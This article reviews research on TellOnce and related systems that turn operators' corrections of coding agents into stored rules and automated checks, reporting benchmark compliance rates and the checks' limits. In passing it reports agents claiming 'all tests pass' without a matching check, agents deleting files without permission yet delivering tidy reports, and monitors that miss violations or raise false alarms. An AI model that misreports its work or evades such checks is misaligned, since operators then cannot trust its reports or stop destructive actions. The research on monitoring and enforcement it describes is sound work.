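In the paper's example of a semantic check, the agent has read a comment explaining that the code retries once because an old proxy closes idle connections. The check passes if the agent rewords the comment but keeps the reason, and fails if the agent keeps the retry but drops the reason.

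Before a check goes live, the model that proposed it also writes three to nine test cases with the verdict it expects for each. For the cleanup rule, these might be a session where the agent deletes its debug log, one where it leaves the log behind, and one where it never makes a log. A second model call reviews the rule, the check and the cases, and labels each case without seeing the expected verdicts or the reasoning behind them. Any disagreement with the expected verdicts rejects the check. If the labels agree, the software runs the check on every case, and those results must all match too. If the model fails to produce a passing check in three rounds, a clear rule becomes guidance.

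Blind labelling can expose a check that doesn't match its rule, but not a rule that doesn't match the operator's intention, because the reviewer starts from the stored rule and never sees the original message.

In a test with 31 correctly worded rules, 19 were impossible to judge reliably from the evidence available during a run, and TellOnce declined to write a check for any of them. Of the other 12, eight got a check that passed all its cases. So about a quarter of the rules could have become constraints, although the researchers chose the 31 and the proportion might differ for an operator's own rules.

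TRACE could compile a check that didn't enforce the rule it came from, as its own worked example shows. A researcher complained about a leftover log file and wanted such files gone "before the project closes". TRACE stored a rule about cleaning up log files at the end of a sub-project, but the check it compiled searched each shell command for file names such as `run_log_1234.log` and blocked the command if it found one. This check would block `cat run_log_1234.log`, which only displays a log, and it would let the agent create `debug.log` and never delete it. TellOnce's instructions now forbid the model to simplify a rule just to make it easier to check.

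### While the agent works

When the operator sends a new request, a model call selects the stored rules that apply, and TellOnce puts their full text into the agent's context. It also includes a fixed instruction that the current request takes precedence over learned rules, so a request for more disk space could lead the agent to ignore D.

The checks run at three stages:

| Stage | Evidence | What a failed check can do | Suitable rule |
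|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | The proposed command | Reject the command | D |
| After the agent writes a file | The file, and earlier events if the rule needs them | Ask for a revision, but not undo the write | Keep comments that explain a workaround |
| Before delivery | The reply and the finished files | Send the work back | Clean up debug files |

A check can pass, fail, not apply, or return "unknown" if the evidence is insufficient. An "unknown" never blocks anything. It sends the agent a reminder before an action or after a write, and at delivery the software only records the uncertainty. But an "unknown" can't cancel an earlier failure on the same unchanged work. Letting uncertain cases through suits a rule about comments, where a needless interruption is worse than a missed violation, but for D the harness should hold a doubtful deletion and ask.

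TellOnce allows three revision requests per user message, shared among all the rules. After that, it records any remaining violations and stops sending the work back. The agent can also appeal once per delivery if it has evidence that a check was wrong. Another model call decides the appeal, and a successful one excuses only that version of the work. The rule doesn't change, so the agent can't use appeals to rewrite its own constraints.

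The plugins that Zhou and colleagues released do less than the software in their experiments. According to their description, the Claude Code plugin checks the agent's work when the agent is about to stop, and the Codex plugin checks it after a tool call. Neither registers a hook that runs before a tool call. An operator who installed the Claude Code plugin and taught it D would have guidance against deleting the uploads and perhaps an alert after a deletion, but nothing that could block the command.

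### Remembering a correction without following it

To measure the gap between remembering and complying, Zhou and colleagues collected two months of one AI researcher's sessions with coding agents. The 32 transcripts contained 142 corrections. The team set aside 19 as test tasks, choosing failures that had happened repeatedly, and used the other 123 to build the memories and the compiled rules. Six models then did the 19 tasks, which contained 29 checks of the researcher's preferences. One of the corrections was about debug files, and the table shows what became of it:

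| Condition | What the agent had to go on | Preference checks satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | Nothing | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a system that stores facts from conversations and retrieves relevant ones | Up to five memories, perhaps including "The user prefers cleanup of debug artifacts" | 42.5% |
| All rules as text | 29 handwritten rules, including one to remove debug files before stopping | 55.0% |
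| Compiled rules | A check that looks for leftover debug files and keeps the run going until they are gone | 70.1% |

Even with every rule in its context, an agent broke nearly half of them. But some adjacent rows differ in more than one way. A person wrote the 29 rules, whereas Mem0 extracted its memories automatically and supplied only a few at a time. As the TRACE paper describes the procedure, agents with compiled rules also got up to three more attempts after a failed check, so retries may account for some of the last 15 points.

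Other studies find a similar gap. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), for example, tests each stored preference twice, once by asking for it directly and once in a situation where it should affect the answer. Even the best systems acted on at most two thirds of the preferences they could recall. Adding memory with Mem0 still raised that share from 16.3% to 54.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 6,541 commits by coding agents with the instruction files in 268 real code repositories. Average compliance was 59.8% across the 2,053 instructions that the researchers could test, but agents followed many instructions every time and many others never. If the same is true of corrections, a check is useful mainly for those that agents never follow, and an operator could find these by first giving agents the rules as guidance and testing which ones they follow.

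Long sessions may widen the gap. According to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), compliance with a simple written instruction tended to fall as the agent wrote more code. Varying the configuration file's length from 25 to 500 lines made no detectable difference.

### The main tests

The October experiments test whether an agent that has been corrected in some tasks behaves better in new ones. Zhou and colleagues invented three users with fixed preferences and had a language model play each one. An agent worked through a series of learning tasks, and the simulated user could correct it once per question. The researchers then froze the contents of the agent's memory system and ran the test tasks without further corrections.

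The tests used two benchmarks, ClawArena and MemoryArena. ClawArena consists of long scenarios in which an agent answers questions and edits files while its information changes, and the test set has 474 questions. The tests used only the group travel planning tasks from MemoryArena, with 415 test questions. A question counted as violated if the agent broke at least one applicable preference.

The tests compared TellOnce with Mem0, PGMem, Zoro and no memory on three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5). TellOnce had the lowest violation rate in all six combinations of model and benchmark. Compared with PGMem, it reduced the violation rate by 19.3 to 42.3 percentage points on ClawArena and by 3.0 to 22.9 points on MemoryArena. Task scores stayed broadly similar.

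A third benchmark, SWE-Together, has programming tasks and a simulated user who only tries to get the task done. After learning from 60 tasks, agents with TellOnce did better work on 49 new ones than agents without memory. But TellOnce could also have the agent repair its work twice before each delivery, so the improvement may not come entirely from the earlier feedback.

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the researchers also tested parts of the system separately. These are the violation rates on ClawArena:

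| What the agent had | Questions with a violation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.8% | |
| All learned rules as text | 54.6% | −45.2 points |
| Only the rules selected for the task, as text | 49.8% | −4.8 points |
| Selected rules and checks | 34.7% | −15.1 points |

Writing the corrections down as rules accounts for 69% of the total improvement, and the checks account for 23%. On MemoryArena, the written rules account for an even larger share. They reduced violations from 56.5% to 16.8%, and the complete system reduced them only slightly further, to 13.6%.

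These figures make a good case for interpreting corrections carefully, even for operators who never set up a hook. *Decision Context* (2026) similarly found, with a different system, that agents followed memories worded as directives more consistently than retrieved descriptions of past corrections. It also found that a rule retrieved in a case it doesn't fit can make the agent's work worse than having no memory.

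The checks matter more for rules that the agent would otherwise keep breaking. On ClawArena they removed about 30% of the violations that remained after the agent had received the selected rules. Still, more than a third of the answers broke at least one preference with everything switched on. Part of the explanation may be the losses at each step. The separate tests suggest that TellOnce records 87.5% of lasting instructions faithfully and finds a valid check for eight of 12 checkable rules. With 47 rules in the library, it selects 93.3% of those that apply. If these steps fail independently, the chance that a checkable correction gets through all of them is:

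`0.875 × 8/12 × 0.933 ≈ 54%`

With 497 rules in the library, the system selects only 80.0% of the applicable ones, and the result falls to about 47%. This is a rough estimate because the three figures come from different small test sets. A correction that gets no check can still work as guidance.

### How far these results carry

One model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote the simulated users' feedback, turned it into rules, wrote the checks, judged the agent's work during the task and scored the final result. The scorer wasn't shown which system had produced an answer, but its misreadings could still favor TellOnce. For example, if GPT-6 Luna took "keep it short" to mean under 100 words when the user meant one sentence, TellOnce would send answers back until they had fewer than 100 words, and the same model would then score them as compliant. The other systems get no feedback from the scoring model before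 their answers are scored. ContextCov's test had a similar weakness. Having people score a sample of the answers would show how much this affects TellOnce's results.

Simulated users also make corrections easier to learn from. When feedback mixed a lasting preference with remarks about the current task, the team passed only the preference to the memory systems. The main tests therefore skip much of the work of deciding whether an operator wants a lasting rule. The team checked the simulation against 790 moments from five real researchers' sessions. It predicted when they would object with 86.4% precision and 95.3% recall, but its objection matched the researcher's preference in only 66.8% of the cases where there was one. The three users in the main tests were different from these five.

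TellOnce also used more computing than the systems it beat. It makes extra model calls to select rules and evaluate work, and it can trigger up to three revisions. A fairer comparison would give an agent with Mem0 the same number of chances to review and revise its answers. The few seconds per round that TRACE added are a poor guide to TellOnce's overhead, because TellOnce's semantic checks require model calls.

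The tests hardly cover preferences that change over time, since the three profiles never changed. That also puts PGMem at a disadvantage. *PGMem* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for personal conversations that links each preference to the events that support, contradict or replace it. For example, if a user who liked pubs gives up drinking and later finds a visit to a pub difficult, the system should stop suggesting pubs. Choi and colleagues built it for small language models and tested it on dialogue, not on coding agents. In the TellOnce experiments it supplied only one retrieved passage per task, even though a question could involve several preferences.

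For the operator in the running example, the biggest limitation is that the scorer checked only the agent's replies and the files it produced. An agent that deleted something without permission and then delivered a tidy report could have scored well, so the main tests offer little evidence about whether the system prevents destructive actions.

The results also depend heavily on the tasks tested. TRACE cut ClawArena violations to 37.6% on new questions from scenarios it had learned from, and to 2.0% on unfamiliar kinds of scenario. On unfamiliar MemoryArena tasks, its violation rate was 97.0%, which the researchers attributed to preferences that none of the learned rules covered.

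No independent replication seems to have appeared. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) discusses TRACE but doesn't rerun it. It points out that a pattern matched against commands can't test what a program does, such as what a function returns when a key is missing. A check for that would have to run the function. A related system, described in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), turns every accepted code review comment into a lasting rule and has run on a platform of more than 35 services. It relies on an instruction file and a checklist that the agent goes through itself, so it can't confirm TellOnce's results for checks run outside the agent.

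### Zoro, where the agent has to show its evidence

The comparison with Zoro is difficult to interpret because Zoro wasn't designed to learn from corrections. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ZORO*, start from rules that a developer has already written. Zoro works in three phases:

1. It rewrites the agent's plan so that each step lists the rules that apply to it. The developer can mark a rule as a reminder, as strict, or as needing a test.
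2. The agent can't mark a step as complete until it has submitted evidence for every strict rule, such as the relevant code or a passing test.
3. The developer reads the evidence and adds notes wherever a rule didn't work as intended. A language model proposes new wordings from the notes, and the developer accepts, edits or rejects each one.

Ma and colleagues tested the first two phases on nine programming tasks with the agent Cline and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two software engineers, who agreed closely with each other, judged the results:

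| Version | Rules followed |
|---|---|
| Rules in an instruction file | 51% |
| The same, and the agent marks steps as complete | 55% |
| Rules written into the plan, no evidence required | 68% |
| Rules written into the plan, evidence required | 80% |

Placing each rule beside the step it concerns accounted for 13 of the 29 points gained, and the evidence requirement for another 12. Rules about the process, such as asking before a destructive action, gained most, rising from 35% to 87%. Rules about the code itself rose from 59% to 75%. Ma and colleagues think agents can pick up many coding rules from the existing code, but not process rules, which leave no trace in it. This result is encouraging because most corrections in the running example are process rules, but it rests on one run per task and 36 sessions in all. The full system used about four times as many tokens as ordinary coding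 with the agent.

Zoro requires the agent to submit evidence but lets the agent decide what counts. Ma and colleagues warn that evidence does not guarantee compliance. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) mentions an experiment in which some agents wrote "all tests pass" without a matching check. For D, the harness should take its evidence from the approval record instead of the agent's account.

In Zoro's third phase, a developer reviews evidence and rewords rules. Twelve experienced programmers each used Zoro for two tasks. After the first, they reworded 13 rules that the agent had applied wrongly, and it applied 12 of them correctly in the second. One participant's rule against showing personal information had led the agent to remove a customer ID that the participant wanted to keep. The participant fixed this by listing what did and didn't count as personal. The main TellOnce tests had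 no equivalent of the third phase, so Zoro's results there don't show how well it works for its intended users.

### When a check stops acceptable work

The main test results for TellOnce don't include how often it sent back work that already complied with the rules. Task scores stayed about the same, so wrongful interventions can't have ruined many tasks, but they could have wasted time without affecting the score. Tests of the components give a rough idea of the error rate. The generated checks wrongly failed one of 88 acceptable test cases, and the semantic checker, tested on finished files, wrongly failed two of 24. The semantic checker's rate is 8.3%, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 27%. If three such checks applied to every reply, and each had an independent 8.3% chance of wrongly failing it, about 23% of fully compliant replies would fail at least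 one.

The rate varies widely among other systems. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that caught most attacks in recorded traces but raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. In *AgentTrust* (2026), coded rules alone missed 5.4% of risky actions and wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe ones. Adding a language model as a second judge cut misses to 0.8% but raised false alarms to 9.0%. In a small trial, consulting the model only when the coded rules were inconclusive kept about 80% of the reduction in misses with about 30% of the extra false alarms.

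Researchers have paid less attention to blocks caused by a wrong rule. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviewed work on access control and enforcement and found that every paper assumed a correct policy. None studied what happens when a policy contradicts itself or its author grants too much access. TellOnce is a partial exception because its developers measured how faithfully it records a correction.

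A correct rule can also block an action the operator has permitted, if the check doesn't cover the place where the permission was given. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) analyzed 22 runs with false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorized the recipient in ordinary text, but the check used only a list of approved recipients. The same could happen with D if the operator approves one deletion through the harness and then types "and the customer exports too". A model could read the permission from the chat and add it to the record, but a mistake by the model could then approve a deletion the operator never agreed to.
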